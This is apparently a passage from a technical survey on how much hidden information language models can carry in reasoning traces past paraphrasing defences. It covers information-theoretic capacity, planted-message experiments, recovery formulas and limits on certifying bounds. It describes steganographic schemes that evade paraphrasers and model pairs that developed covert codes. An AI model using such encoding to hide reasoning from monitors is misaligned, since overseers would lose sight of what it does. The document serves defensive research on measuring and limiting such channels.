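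How much information a paraphrasing failure leaks depends on whether the reader can tell where it happened. Suppose each sentence has four equally likely phrasings, worth 2 bits, and the paraphraser leaves one sentence in ten untouched. If it rewrites the others in a recognizably different style, the reader knows which sentences are original and gets 0.2 bits per sentence on average. If it picks at random among the four phrasings, the reader can't distinguish untouched sentences from rewrites that happen to match the original, and the average falls to 0.02 bits. A paraphraser that reproduces the writer's normal range of phrasings therefore leaks less than one with a distinctive style.

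### The cost of removing more

Roger and Greenblatt tested an ordinary paraphraser and a context-aware one, which also sees the question and is told to keep only what helps answer it. With no hidden message, paraphrasing lowered the quality scores of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to general instructions by 8%. On maths questions, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models. They expect larger losses in tasks where the exact wording matters, such as writing poetry or making a text clearer.

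They also tried two harsher treatments on the maths questions. One deleted GPT-4's working and kept only its final choice among five options. The other had GPT-3.5 write fresh working from scratch with GPT-4's answer as a hint. Both are strong defences against hidden content, because a choice among five options can carry at most 2.3 bits. But GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated the context-aware paraphrases higher, and these kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. A paraphraser is useful only if it preserves insights that the weaker model could not have produced alone.

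These scores measured only how good the working looked, not whether the final answer was correct. For a reasoning trace, it matters more whether the model can continue from the reworded version and still reach the right answer. Lanham and colleagues came closer to testing this when they found that rewording left accuracy about the same, but they used a 2023 model and problems that are easy by current standards.

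A paraphrase can read well and still change the reasoning. One published example asks for the probability of drawing a king and then a heart. The original answer multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20, while the paraphrase does the same multiplication correctly and gets 1/208. Both answers are wrong, since the probability is 1/52. Correcting the arithmetic also removed any information that a deliberate error might have carried. But the paraphraser changed the conclusion without being asked to, and introducing an error in the same way would be enough to ruin the result of a long derivation.

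### Capacity as a game

Before language models existed, researchers had already studied how much a sender can hide when an adversary may alter the signal. They worked mainly on watermarks in images and sound. Moulin and O'Sullivan (2000), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, treat hiding as a game between a hider, who wants to get as many bits through as possible, and an attacker, who wants to let through as few as possible. Distortion limits constrain both of them. The hider may change the original, or cover, only so much before the result looks wrong, and the attacker may damage the marked signal only so much before it becomes useless to everybody. Capacity is the value of this game:

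$$C = \max_{\text{encoder}}\ \min_{\text{attack}}\ \big[\,I(U;Y) - I(U;T)\,\big]$$

$T$ is the cover, $Y$ is what arrives after the attack, and $U$ is a codeword that the encoder chooses to suit both the message and the cover. The second term is the loss from having to work around a cover that the hider did not choose. Wang and Moulin prove a formula of this form for hiding that must also be perfectly undetectable.

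A language model writes its own text, so there is no cover to work around and the second term vanishes. For that case, with the text held to its normal distribution, Wang and Moulin give a simpler result:

$$C = \min_{\text{attack}:\ \mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)]\le D}\ I(X;Y)$$

Here $d$ measures damage and $D$ is the largest average damage the attacker may do. When $D$ is zero, the attacker can change nothing and the capacity is $H(X)$, the entropy ceiling from before. If the text is a series of fair coin flips and the attacker may reverse a fraction $D$ of them, the capacity is $1-h(D)$ bits per flip, where $h(D)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $D$ and $1-D$. Reversing 5% of the flips leaves 0.71 bits, 25% leaves 0.19, and 50% leaves none. An attacker with no limit on damage can reduce the capacity to zero by replacing the text with an unrelated one.

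Capacity constrains the attacker as well as the hider, as O'Sullivan explains in Washington University's *Theory can help disable terrorists’ messages*. If the capacity within a given distortion limit is 30 bits, no paraphraser that stays within that limit can stop the best writer from hiding 30 bits. To reduce that number, a developer would have to accept more distortion of the trace.

In this game the attacker moves second and responds to the hider's strategy. Roger and Greenblatt use the same order because a developer would train the paraphraser after freezing the weights of the model it defends against. If the developer keeps training the model with the paraphraser in place, the order reverses. The model then adapts to a fixed paraphraser and can get at least as much hidden information through as before, possibly more.

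Moulin and O'Sullivan's longer 2003 paper of the same title reports that many existing hiding systems operated far below capacity. If that is also true of codes for text, the rate of a researcher's best code may be far below the maximum.

### What counts as damage to a trace

Applying the theory to a reasoning trace requires a definition of distortion. The number of changed words, analogous to the number of changed pixels in an image, would be a poor measure because a paraphraser can change every word and do no harm. Huo and Xiang set separate limits on changes to the signal and changes to its meaning, for both the hider and the attacker. An attacker that may not change the meaning can only replace the signal with another that means the same thing, as an ideal paraphraser does. In their model, the hider chooses only the meaning, and the wording is random. They show that when neither side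 may change the meaning, the capacity cannot exceed that of the older theory.

Allowing no change of meaning is stricter than a developer needs. The developer cares whether the model still solves the problem, so a better measure of distortion would be the drop in accuracy when the model continues from the reworded trace. Under that measure, a paraphraser could swap test values and reorder checks without adding distortion, and the capacity would be below $H(S\mid Q)$. However, the theory limits only the average distortion, and one wrong digit in a trace of 10,000 tokens can make the answer wrong while barely changing that average.

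The simplest formulas also assume that the symbols of the cover are independent and that the attack treats each symbol separately, but a paraphraser merges sentences, reorders clauses and changes the length of the text. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Pearlman, 2009) gives a general formula that also covers encoders and attacks whose statistics change over time. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) deals with a single use of the channel, whereas the older results assume an endless sequence. Such work removes some of the unrealistic assumptions, but nobody appears to have used it to calculate a capacity for paraphrased text.

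### Could semantic entropy give the ceiling?

$H(S\mid Q)$ is an entropy over meanings, often called semantic entropy. In principle, one could estimate it by sampling many traces for the same prompt from a reference model, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy of the groups. No published study seems to have done this to bound how much information survives paraphrasing, so what follows is inference.

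Sampling whole traces would not work, because an estimate from 1,000 samples cannot exceed $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, however varied the meanings are. Two long traces rarely have the same meaning on every point, so nearly every sample would form its own group and the estimate would reflect only the sample size. Measuring 30 bits this way would take around a billion traces.

Working one step at a time is more practical. The entropy of the whole meaning is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each given the meaning of the steps before it:

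$$H(S\mid Q) = \sum_i H(S_i\mid Q,S_{<i})$$

At each step, one would sample a few dozen continuations, rewording the text so far before each sample, and group them by meaning. If every sample followed the same wording, the estimate would depend on that wording, which could make the next step look more predictable than it is and the estimated ceiling too low.

The estimate would also depend on the judge that groups continuations by meaning. Separating two continuations that mean the same thing makes the ceiling too high, which is a safe error, while merging two that differ makes it too low. The judge in Denamganaï's experiment correctly classified 81% of 16 pairs with the same meaning and 96% of 56 pairs with different meanings, so most of its errors would be in the safe direction. But those pairs were short remarks about a market, and steps of a proof or a program are much harder to group.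 Even a perfect judge would give only the first term of the bound for a real paraphraser. The leak from wording depends on the particular paraphraser and has to be measured by experiment.

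## Measuring capacity by planting messages and recovering them

A researcher can measure how much hidden information survives a real paraphraser by planting a known message in a text and counting how often a reader recovers it after the rewrite. Roger and Greenblatt did this in 2023 with their pipeline of writer, paraphraser and reader. The message was a random string of $n$ bits, and a judge scored the answer's quality before and after the rewrite. Quality matters because training would eliminate a code that made the answers worse, and nobody would use a paraphraser that did so.

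Because the string is random, it has exactly $n$ bits of entropy, and nobody can infer it from the question. If the reader recovers the string more often than chance, the information must have come through the text.

Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs to hide and recover the messages rather than training a model to do it, because training is expensive and might have missed good codes. The programs could call language models as often as needed. They could also run long calculations and share a key with the reader in advance. A model working alone might not be able to do either, so Roger and Greenblatt expected their estimates to be too high, if anything.

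The six schemes tested were of three kinds. Two were watermarks, which nudge token probabilities to leave a faint statistical pattern across the whole text. Two used a fixed list of 16 or 64 items, each standing for one message. In the other two, a language model had to devise its own way to hide a 30-bit string. The watermarks need access to token probabilities, so they ran on Llama2-7B-Chat. The other schemes mainly used GPT-4 to generate the text, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as a second model.

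The questions were 256 random items from AlpacaEval and the 254 items in AQUA-RAT's validation set. GPT-3.5-Turbo was both the ordinary and the context-aware paraphraser. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer from an earlier OpenAI model, and the quality score was the percentage of comparisons the answer won. Roger and Greenblatt also scored the writer's ordinary answers, which let them separate the quality lost by hiding a message from the quality lost by paraphrasing.

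### From recovered messages to bits

Suppose the reader recovers the whole string with frequency $f$. Its guess leaves two kinds of uncertainty. One is whether the guess is right, which is worth

$$H_2(f) = -f\log_2 f-(1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

bits. The other arises only when the guess is wrong, because any of the remaining $2^n-1$ strings could then be the true one. Roger and Greenblatt treat those strings as equally likely, which gives their estimate of the information that gets through:

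$$C = n - H_2(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

If a reader recovers a 4-bit string half the time, the uncertainty about whether its guess is right subtracts 1 bit from the 4. When the guess is wrong, any of the 15 other strings could be the correct one, which subtracts another $0.5\times\log_2 15 \approx 1.95$ bits. That leaves about 1.05 bits, so recovering half the messages transmits only about a quarter of the information. A reader that guesses at random is right 1/16 of the time, and the formula then gives exactly zero.

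With long strings, a small success rate can produce the same number of bits. A reader that recovers a 30-bit string in 8% of answers gets 2.0 bits per answer by this formula, even though all 30 bits may arrive in about one answer out of twelve and none in the rest. If the reader can also tell which of its guesses are right, perhaps because the failures look like garbage, the average rises to 2.4 bits. In a sample of 256 answers, 8% is only about 20 successes, so the 2.0-bit estimate has a standard error of about 0.45 bits.

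The formula has the same form as Fano's inequality, a standard result for the minimum information implied by a success rate when all messages are equally likely. The true amount can be much higher, because the formula counts partly correct guesses as failures. A reader that always got the first 15 bits of a 30-bit string and guessed the rest would recover the whole string once in 32,768 tries on average. The estimate would be almost zero, even though 15 bits get through every time. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their formula underestimates the information transmitted, and they compared it with two others.

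One alternative treats each bit as a separate channel. If bit $i$ arrives wrong with frequency $f_i$, then

$$C = n-\sum_i H_2(f_i)$$

This gives the correct 15 bits in the example above, but it gives too low a figure when the reader recovers either the whole message or none of it. For example, if the reader recovers a 30-bit string 8% of the time and otherwise gets a random one, each bit is wrong in about 46% of answers, and the formula gives 0.14 bits instead of 2.0.

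The other alternative counts the wrong bits in each guess. If a fraction $f_k$ of guesses have exactly $k$ wrong bits, then

$$C = n+\sum_k f_k\log_2\frac{f_k}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ bits are wrong. This formula gives 2.0 bits in the all-or-nothing case and 5.7 bits when the first 15 bits always arrive. However, it has to estimate many frequencies from one small sample, so it finds patterns in noise. On 256 random 30-bit messages, where the true value is zero, it gave 0.1 bits.

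If the frequencies are exact and the strings are random, none of the three formulas can exceed the information the reader's guess contains. A cautious researcher would therefore compute all three, subtract what noise alone would produce, and take the highest. In Roger and Greenblatt's data, the choice of formula made little difference to the overall result, although the separate-bits formula gave values far too low for some schemes.

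### What got through in 2023

Before paraphrasing, some schemes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, they almost always carried under 2 bits per answer, and only the schemes that harmed quality the most exceeded 1 bit. The paraphraser removed much more of the hidden information when it could see the question, especially when the writer had hidden its message in an irrelevant detail that the paraphraser could drop.

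The headline limit of 3 bits per kilobyte seems to describe the shortest answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo's maths answers averaged 748 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is 2.7 bits per kilobyte. GPT-4's maths answers averaged 1,120 bytes, so the same 2 bits would be 1.8 bits per kilobyte.

These rates come from texts of about a kilobyte and may not hold for long traces. A code that uses only the opening of an answer carries the same few bits whether the answer is one kilobyte long or a hundred. But if a developer paraphrases a long trace piece by piece, each piece has its own opening, and the rate per kilobyte could stay about the same.

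Besides the 8% loss of quality on AlpacaEval, paraphrasing GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo lengthened the wait by about half, though it raised the cost by only 5% at October 2023 prices.

The headline figure also assumes that something penalizes abnormal answers. Some schemes produced good answers with odd features, such as long, unheard-of acronyms, which the paraphraser often copied. So Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate how suspicious each answer looked, given the question, on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalized any answer scoring above 0.5. This filter caught the most blatant high-capacity scheme. A version adapted to the filter still got an average of 2 bits per answer through the paraphraser, without incurring a suspicion penalty and with only a small loss of quality.

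The earlier estimate $nq(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance of noticing the string, shows why paraphrasing alone was not enough. The average payload of a 30-bit string falls below 2 bits only if $q$ is above about 93%, or so low that the reader rarely notices the string either. At $q=0.5$, a filter that independently caught three quarters of the strings the paraphraser missed would reduce the payload from 7.5 bits to 1.9. The estimate assumes that the reader and the paraphraser notice the string independently. If the paraphraser noticed every string the reader did, nothing would get through at any value of $q$.

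### Bit errors in a trained model

Roger and Greenblatt left training a hiding scheme into a model to later work. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, describes a model trained to hide random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.62 at telling it from normal output, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then reworded the texts under 13 prompts, ranging from minimal edits to structural rewrites. The share of wrong bits rose from 12.8% to 48.7%.

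The 1.8 bits per token is a raw rate. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), the standard measure in this field is the number of embedded bits divided by the number of tokens. That counts every bit the writer puts in, whether or not the reader gets it right. To compare the figure with a capacity, one has to subtract the cost of the errors. If each bit is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others and equally often for zeros and ones, the conversion is

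$$\text{reliable rate} = \text{raw rate}\times\big(1-H_2(p)\big)$$

Before paraphrasing, the error rate is 12.8% and $1-H_2(p)$ is about 0.45, so the reliable rate is about 0.81 bits per token. After paraphrasing, if 48.7% is the average error rate over the 13 prompts, $1-H_2(p)$ is about 0.0005 and the reliable rate falls to about 0.0009 bits per token. A 128-bit secret takes up about 71 tokens, so those tokens would carry about 57 reliable bits before paraphrasing and 0.06 afterwards. At the lower rate, a 40,000-token trace could carry about 35 bits, compared with 480 under Roger and Greenblatt's limit.

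Xiong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization*, use the same conversion to compare schemes whose text someone has altered in transit. For one scheme, a raw rate of 2.47 bits per token became an effective rate of 0.07. That corresponds to about 40% wrong bits. The gap between 0.07 and 0.0009 shows how sensitive the conversion is near 50%, where errors amount to coin flips. If the error rate is $\tfrac12-\delta$ and $\delta$ is small,

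$$1-H_2\!\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)\approx 2.89\,\delta^2$$

so an error rate twice as far from 50% gives four times the capacity. Small differences in this range are also hard to measure. Telling 48.7% apart from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 6,000 bits, or 46 secrets of 128 bits each.

The assumption of independent errors can make the reliable rate too low, for the same reason as in the separate-bits formula. Xiong and colleagues describe bit-slippage, a failure that affects codes that pack a varying number of bits into each part of the text. If the reader drops one bit near the start, every later bit is shifted by one place, and about half of them look wrong even though almost the whole message is there. An error rate close to 50% can therefore mean either that the information is gone or that the bits are only misaligned. If slippage caused some of the errors in the trained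 model, more than 0.0009 bits per token survived.

### What an average can hide

The 48.7% error rate is an average over 13 prompts, which may differ a great deal. All 13 could have left about 48.7% of the bits wrong, or 12 could have destroyed the message completely, with 50% errors, while the last left only 33.1% of the bits wrong. With that last prompt, the reliable rate would be about 0.15 bits per token, 170 times the rate calculated from the average. Over 40,000 tokens, the model could get about 6,000 bits through instead of 35.

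Averaging error rates always underestimates the average capacity. Capacity grows with the square of the error rate's distance from 50%, so one leaky prompt raises the average capacity more than its effect on the average error rate suggests. In this example, averaging the 13 capacities gives 0.012 bits per token, while converting the average error rate gives 0.0009. Neither average is much use to a developer, who will probably deploy a single prompt and needs to know the capacity under that one. The leakiest prompts are likely to be those that ask for minimal edits, which a developer would also prefer for quality.

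Work on watermarks shows that different kinds of rewriting can have very different effects on detection. *BiMark* (2025) tests how often a detector finds a watermark after DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, rewrites the text. In passages of 100 tokens, the detector found the paper's own watermark 98.4% of the time before rewriting. The rate fell to 78.4% when DIPPER mainly replaced words, 95.7% when it mainly moved sentences around, and 70.9% when it did both. Reporting only the average of these three rates, about 82%, would obscure how little reordering alone reduced detection.

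The length of the text mattered even more. After the strongest rewriting, the detector found the watermark 98.4% of the time at 300 tokens, compared with 59.9% at 50 tokens. The paraphraser weakened the pattern in each sentence, but over a longer passage the detector could add up what remained. These percentages don't measure payload, because detecting a watermark answers only one yes-or-no question. They show that a paraphraser can look effective on short samples and still fail at 300 tokens, which is much shorter than a typical reasoning trace.

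Results also vary from one rewrite to the next. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) used DIPPER to paraphrase each text several times and computed a p-value for every version, which is the probability that text without a watermark would look at least as watermarked. The spread of these p-values was about four times as large as the spread from replacing 30% of the tokens at random. A paraphraser may rewrite one passage thoroughly and barely change the next, while random replacement does roughly the same damage everywhere. Paraphrasing each text only once and reporting the mean hides this variation.

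Some watermarks carry a longer message, such as a number that identifies the user, which makes them more like the planted-message test. *StealthInk* (2025) and *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) both use 24-bit messages, in 300 and 200 tokens respectively, for a raw rate of about 0.1 bits per token. One older scheme in the *StealthInk* comparison recovered 94.4% of the bits before any rewording, which is equivalent to 16.5 reliable bits out of 24. Two paraphrasers each markedly reduced the accuracy of every scheme in that comparison. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking* found that accuracy fell further as DIPPER replaced more words and moved more sentences. These results agree with Roger and Greenblatt's, even though watermark designers have worked for years to make their messages survive.

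### Tests on reasoning traces and on recent models

Most of these figures come from ordinary answers or general text, but Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, planted messages in reasoning traces. They tested four open-weight models on 500 maths problems and 198 difficult science questions. Each model split its trace into steps and hid one random bit in each step, for an average of between 4.4 and 6.4 bits per trace. This figure is the number of bits planted, although Zhou and May call it the channel capacity. A longer trace or a denser code could have held more.

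Without a paraphraser, at most 1.3% of the bits were wrong, so each trace reliably carried about 4.0 to 5.8 bits. The traces also mostly led to the same final answers as before. With an ordinary paraphraser, messages encoded in the trace's meaning survived better than messages encoded in specific words, in every combination of model and dataset, by up to 35.8 percentage points. This agrees with the theoretical result that an ideal paraphraser removes information carried by wording and preserves information carried by meaning.

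Zhou and May also told a paraphraser what kind of content to look for and flatten. This lowered the share of messages that arrived intact by 58 to 72 percentage points compared with ordinary paraphrasing, so at least 58% must have survived the ordinary paraphraser in those tests. With that figure and the average message lengths above, Roger and Greenblatt's formula gives at least about 1.6 bits per trace. This is close to Roger and Greenblatt's 2 bits per answer, but they needed 30-bit strings to get that much through, while Zhou and May's code planted only four to six bits.

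Deleting the trace would close the channel but also sharply reduce accuracy. In the three models that Zhou and May tested without a trace, accuracy fell by 28 to 43 points on the maths problems and by 20 to 33 points on the science questions.

Zhou and May's bit-error rates understate the errors a real reader would make. A paraphraser can merge two steps or split one, which leaves the reader with the wrong number of bits. Zhou and May align the recovered string with the original before counting errors, but a real reader doesn't have the original. The share of messages that arrive intact doesn't have this problem.

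Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, measured hidden messages between pairs of more recent models. The sender knew which of four values was the secret one and had been told not to reveal it. It wrote short reports on a public document, and the receiver had to guess the value. The models started without a shared code, but after each round both learned whether the guess was right. Over 60 rounds, pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol developed their own convention, and by the end the receiver was right 98.8% of the time. A receiver that read the same reports with no memory of the earlier rounds was right 26% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

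When another copy of the model reworded these final reports, the receiver's accuracy fell to 45%. Four equally likely values carry 2 bits, so Roger and Greenblatt's formula applies with $n=2$. It gives 1.89 bits per report before rewording and 0.14 afterwards, a drop of 93%. But three new pairs still learned to communicate even though their reports were reworded from the first round.

The two results differ because only the new pairs could try things out against the paraphraser and keep what worked. The ten original pairs had settled on a code before the paraphraser appeared, as in Roger and Greenblatt's test, and the code stopped working. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, the sender already knew the secret, so neither figure measures how well a model could pass intermediate steps to itself.

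Anwar and colleagues also found that a paraphraser trained for the purpose narrowed the steganographic gap.

### How much depends on the reader

A planted message can go missing because the writer failed to hide it, because the paraphraser destroyed it, or because the reader failed to find it. The recovery rate $f$ doesn't distinguish between these causes. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,200 texts in which three models had tried to hide short messages, with no paraphraser involved. A fixed program searched each text for the message in several known forms. In 168 texts, the program could reconstruct the message although the model acting as reader had not.

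The number of messages recovered depended heavily on which model read the texts. Tailor and colleagues gave the same 158 texts to three models, with the same instructions. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. A test using only Claude-Haiku-4.5 would have led to the conclusion that the texts carried almost no hidden information. Gemini-3.5-Flash had written 153 of the texts, which fits the worry that a model recognizes its own writing habits better than other models do, but doesn't prove it.

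Much of the gap arose because the readers did not know how to find the messages. On another set of 72 texts, Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered 5 messages with the original instructions and 57 when the instructions explained how to extract the hidden symbols. GPT-5.4-mini went from 16 to 30. The texts were identical both times, so they already contained the information the models had missed. A low recovery rate after paraphrasing could likewise reflect a reader that has not adjusted to the paraphraser's style.

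A reader's score can also overestimate the hidden information when the messages are ordinary words, because the reader can fill in part of a message from its knowledge of the language. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden message differed from the original by one letter, and checked that the new message was there. Gemini-3.5-Flash still returned the original message in 44 cases and the edited one in four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. In the first test, it had probably been correcting an odd-looking letter to make a familiar word. Roger and Greenblatt's random strings avoid this problem because no string is more plausible than another.

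A program that searches the text directly is a useful check on the reader, but it finds only the forms its programmers anticipated. After inspecting the texts, Tailor and colleagues added six search procedures, which found messages in 706 texts in forms that the writer's instructions had not spelled out. Of those texts, 675 came from Gemini-3.5-Flash. Under one set of instructions, that model recovered 331 of its own 400 messages, while the original program found none of them in the form it was looking for.

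## When a measured rate counts as an upper bound

A planted-message test measures how much one particular scheme gets past one particular paraphraser. Capacity is the maximum over all schemes, so the measured rate is only a lower bound on it. A developer usually wants the opposite kind of statement, that a model cannot hide more than so many bits. Write $R_{\text{test}}$ for the rate of the best scheme that researchers tried, $R_{\text{model}}$ for the highest rate the model itself could reach, and $C$ for the capacity. Then

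$$R_{\text{test}}\le C \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{model}}\le C$$

but neither inequality settles which of the two rates is larger. Roger and Greenblatt get from one to the other with an assumption: researchers can build schemes at least as good as any that a language model could implement. If that is true, $R_{\text{model}}\le R_{\text{test}}$, and the measured rate is an upper bound on what the model can do. It is still not an upper bound on capacity, because there may be a better scheme that neither the researchers nor the model can find. The limit of 3 bits per kilobyte is an upper bound only in this conditional sense.

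### Could a model beat the researchers' schemes?

Roger and Greenblatt give several reasons to think it could not. Their programs could run long calculations, such as hash functions that scramble their input, and could share a random seed and other settings chosen beforehand. Researchers can also spend hundreds of hours on trial and error, and developers could keep the most sensitive results of that work out of training data.

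The point about prior agreement is weaker for encoded reasoning, because the same model writes and reads the trace and doesn't need to exchange a key.

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model better encoding schemes than researchers can devise. Roger and Greenblatt draw a comparison with AlphaGo, which learned to play Go better than the humans whose games it had trained on. After a long training run, a language model might exploit irregularities of language that people have never noticed and cannot easily get it to reveal. Roger and Greenblatt also describe their own schemes as quite simple.

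Later results without a paraphraser count against the premise. None of the 2023 schemes planted more than 30 bits in an answer, but the model trained in 2026 to hide 128-bit secrets could reliably carry about 0.8 bits per token, or 200 bits per kilobyte. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2023 schemes had to survive paraphrasing and there was no reason to plant more bits. After paraphrasing, the trained model's rate was well below the 2023 limit, as calculated from its average error rate.

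Researchers may also fail to recognize the codes that models use. Tailor and colleagues first searched their 7,200 texts with one set of procedures, which found the hidden message in 49.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's texts and 42.8% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's, the lowest share of the three models. After they inspected the texts and added six procedures, Gemini's share rose to 71.0%, the highest of the three. In 946 of the 4,821 successful recoveries, the program still could not find the message, and it did not appear openly in the text. The messages were ordinary words, so the reader may have completed some of them from a partial encoding. But if researchers cannot explain how a fifth of the recovered messages were conveyed, they will find it hard to claim that no model has a better scheme than theirs.

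The premise also means that a bound applies only to the models tested. Roger and Greenblatt warn that the gap between the best model in use and the best model too weak to hide messages well could become much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Paraphrasing might then lower quality too much, and their method offers no way to predict when that would happen.

### Who adapts last

The amount of information that gets through can depend on whether the writer or the developer commits first, even when the available codes and paraphrasers are the same. Suppose there are two codes and two paraphrasers. The first paraphraser destroys the first code but lets 2 bits of the second through, and the second paraphraser does the reverse. If the writer has to commit first, the developer picks the paraphraser that destroys the writer's code, and nothing gets through. If the developer commits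 first, the writer picks the code that the chosen paraphraser doesn't destroy and gets 2 bits through.

Roger and Greenblatt assume the paraphraser can respond to the encoding scheme, so they left out schemes that would stop working once a paraphraser had trained against them. These include jailbreaks, which are texts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and searches for answer structures that the pararaphraser happens not to reword properly. However, they left this training to future work and prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase without fine-tuning it. If a developer deployed the same prompted paraphraser, one of the excluded schemes might therefore get more than 3 bits per kilobyte past it.

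The amount of information that survives paraphrasing can change a lot when the writer adapts. Denamganaï cites work by Mathew and colleagues (2025) in which readers still decoded one-bit codes optimized against paraphrasers over 90% of the time on AQUA-RAT. If zeros and ones are misread equally often, 90% accuracy corresponds to $1-H_2(0.1)\approx 0.53$ bits per message. That is below the 2 bits per answer of the 2023 experiments, so the two results are compatible. But the codes were limited to one bit per message, so the result doesn't show how much a longer code could carry after the same kind of optimization.

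### What a few hundred trials can show

Even for a single scheme, the rate is only an estimate. The direct way to estimate mutual information is to count how often each message leads to each guess and put the observed frequencies into the definition. With few trials the result is too high on average, because chance makes some combinations of message and guess more common than others, and the calculation treats this as information. For $a$ possible messages and $b$ possible guesses in $N$ trials, a channel that carries nothing will appear to carry about

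$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

The Miller–Madow correction, a standard remedy, adds $(k-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits to each of the entropy of the messages, the entropy of the guesses and their joint entropy, where $k$ is the number of different outcomes that occurred. The joint entropy has the most outcomes, so it gets the largest addition, and because it is subtracted in calculating mutual information, the estimate comes down.

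With four messages and 256 trials, the excess is only about 0.03 bits. With 16 messages, there are as many combinations of message and guess as trials, and the approximation is no longer accurate. A channel that carries no information then appears to carry about 0.7 bits on average, and the correction removes only about half of that because many combinations never occur. The exact-recovery formula has a bias of only about 0.003 bits in 256 trials because it estimates just one frequency.

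A researcher can also measure the excess directly by pairing each guess with the message from a different trial. McAllester and Stratos (2018) applied this kind of check to their own estimator in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. The estimator gave 120 bits of shared information for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for articles paired at random.

When the figure is meant to serve as a ceiling, too high an estimate is the safer error. A run of failures is more likely to mislead. Suppose a reader never recovers the exact message in 256 trials with random 30-bit strings. The true success rate $f$ need not be zero. At 95% confidence, the largest value compatible with the result satisfies

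$$(1-f)^{256}=0.05$$

so $f$ could be as high as about 1.2%. The exact-recovery formula is then close to $30f-H_2(f)$, which is 0.35 minus 0.09, or 0.26 bits per answer. At about a kilobyte per answer, a trace of 40,000 tokens is as long as 160 answers. If the same rate applied to every kilobyte, the trace could carry about 40 bits, although the reader never recovered a single message in the test. It would take about 5,300 trials without a success to bring the limit down to 0.01 bits per answer. And if the researcher had tried six schemes and wanted 95% confidence about all of them together, the limit after 256 failures each would be 0.42 bits instead of 0.26.

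Because the formula counts partly correct guesses as failures, the limit of 0.26 bits holds only if the channel delivers either the whole message or nothing.

### Certifying a bound from samples

McAllester and Stratos prove that samples can certify only small lower bounds on mutual information unless one makes assumptions about the distribution. Take any method that turns $N$ independent samples into a figure, and suppose that the true mutual information is at least that figure with 99% probability, whatever distribution the samples come from. With 50 samples or more, there is at least a 96% chance that the figure will be no higher than

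$$2\ln N+5$$

in nats, which are units of about 1.44 bits. That is 23 bits for 256 samples and 47 bits for a million. To certify the 480 bits that a long trace could carry at the 2023 limit, a researcher would need around $10^{71}$ samples.

A sample with no repeats gives little evidence of how many different traces a model can produce. If a researcher draws 256 traces and no two are alike, the model might have an unlimited number to choose from, or it might have only about ten million, since a repeat would still be very unlikely. Ten million equally likely traces have about 23 bits of entropy, and a trace cannot carry more information than its entropy.

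Planting random messages avoids this limit because the researcher knows the message's entropy rather than having to estimate it. If a reader recovered all of 256 random 128-bit strings, the true success rate would be at least 98.8% at 95% confidence. The exact-recovery formula would then certify about 126 bits per message, far above 23.

Even when the entropy of the message is known, an upper bound on the information requires showing that some uncertainty about the message would remain for every possible reader. Testing a particular reader gives only a lower bound, because it shows that the uncertainty left after seeing the paraphrased text, $H(M\mid Y)$, is no more than some amount. Samples cannot establish an upper bound in general, because encrypted text looks random to a reader without the key, no matter how much of it there is. McAllester and Stratos point out that nobody can rule out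 a future model that predicts the data far better than current ones. They call lower bounds on entropy "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence" and find it unsurprising that such proofs are out of reach.

Samples can certify one upper bound, namely the entropy ceiling. Cross-entropy is the average number of bits of surprise that a chosen model $q$ assigns to the traces, and it is never lower than their true entropy. McAllester and Stratos show that a sample average estimates it well even when it is large. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

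$$H(X)\le \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 q(x_i)+F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $F$ is the most surprise that $q$ can assign to any one trace. For traces of 1,000 tokens and at most 20 bits of surprise per token, $F$ is 20,000 bits. With 10,000 traces and 95% confidence, the second term is then about 270 bits per trace, or 0.27 bits per token. Added to a measured cross-entropy of 0.6 bits per token, this certifies a ceiling of about 0.87.

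This ceiling is valid but loose, since it includes every honest variation in the text as possible hidden content. It is about 70 times the 0.012 bits per token that the 2023 limit implies after paraphrasing. Any lower ceiling depends on an assumption, such as that the paraphraser removes all the original wording, that the text can take only a few forms, or that researchers have tested the strongest scheme.

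### Writer, paraphraser or reader

A recovery rate combines three separate abilities. If the writer manages to encode the message with probability $w$, the message survives paraphrasing with probability $s$, and the reader finds a surviving message with probability $r$, then

$$f=w\,s\,r$$

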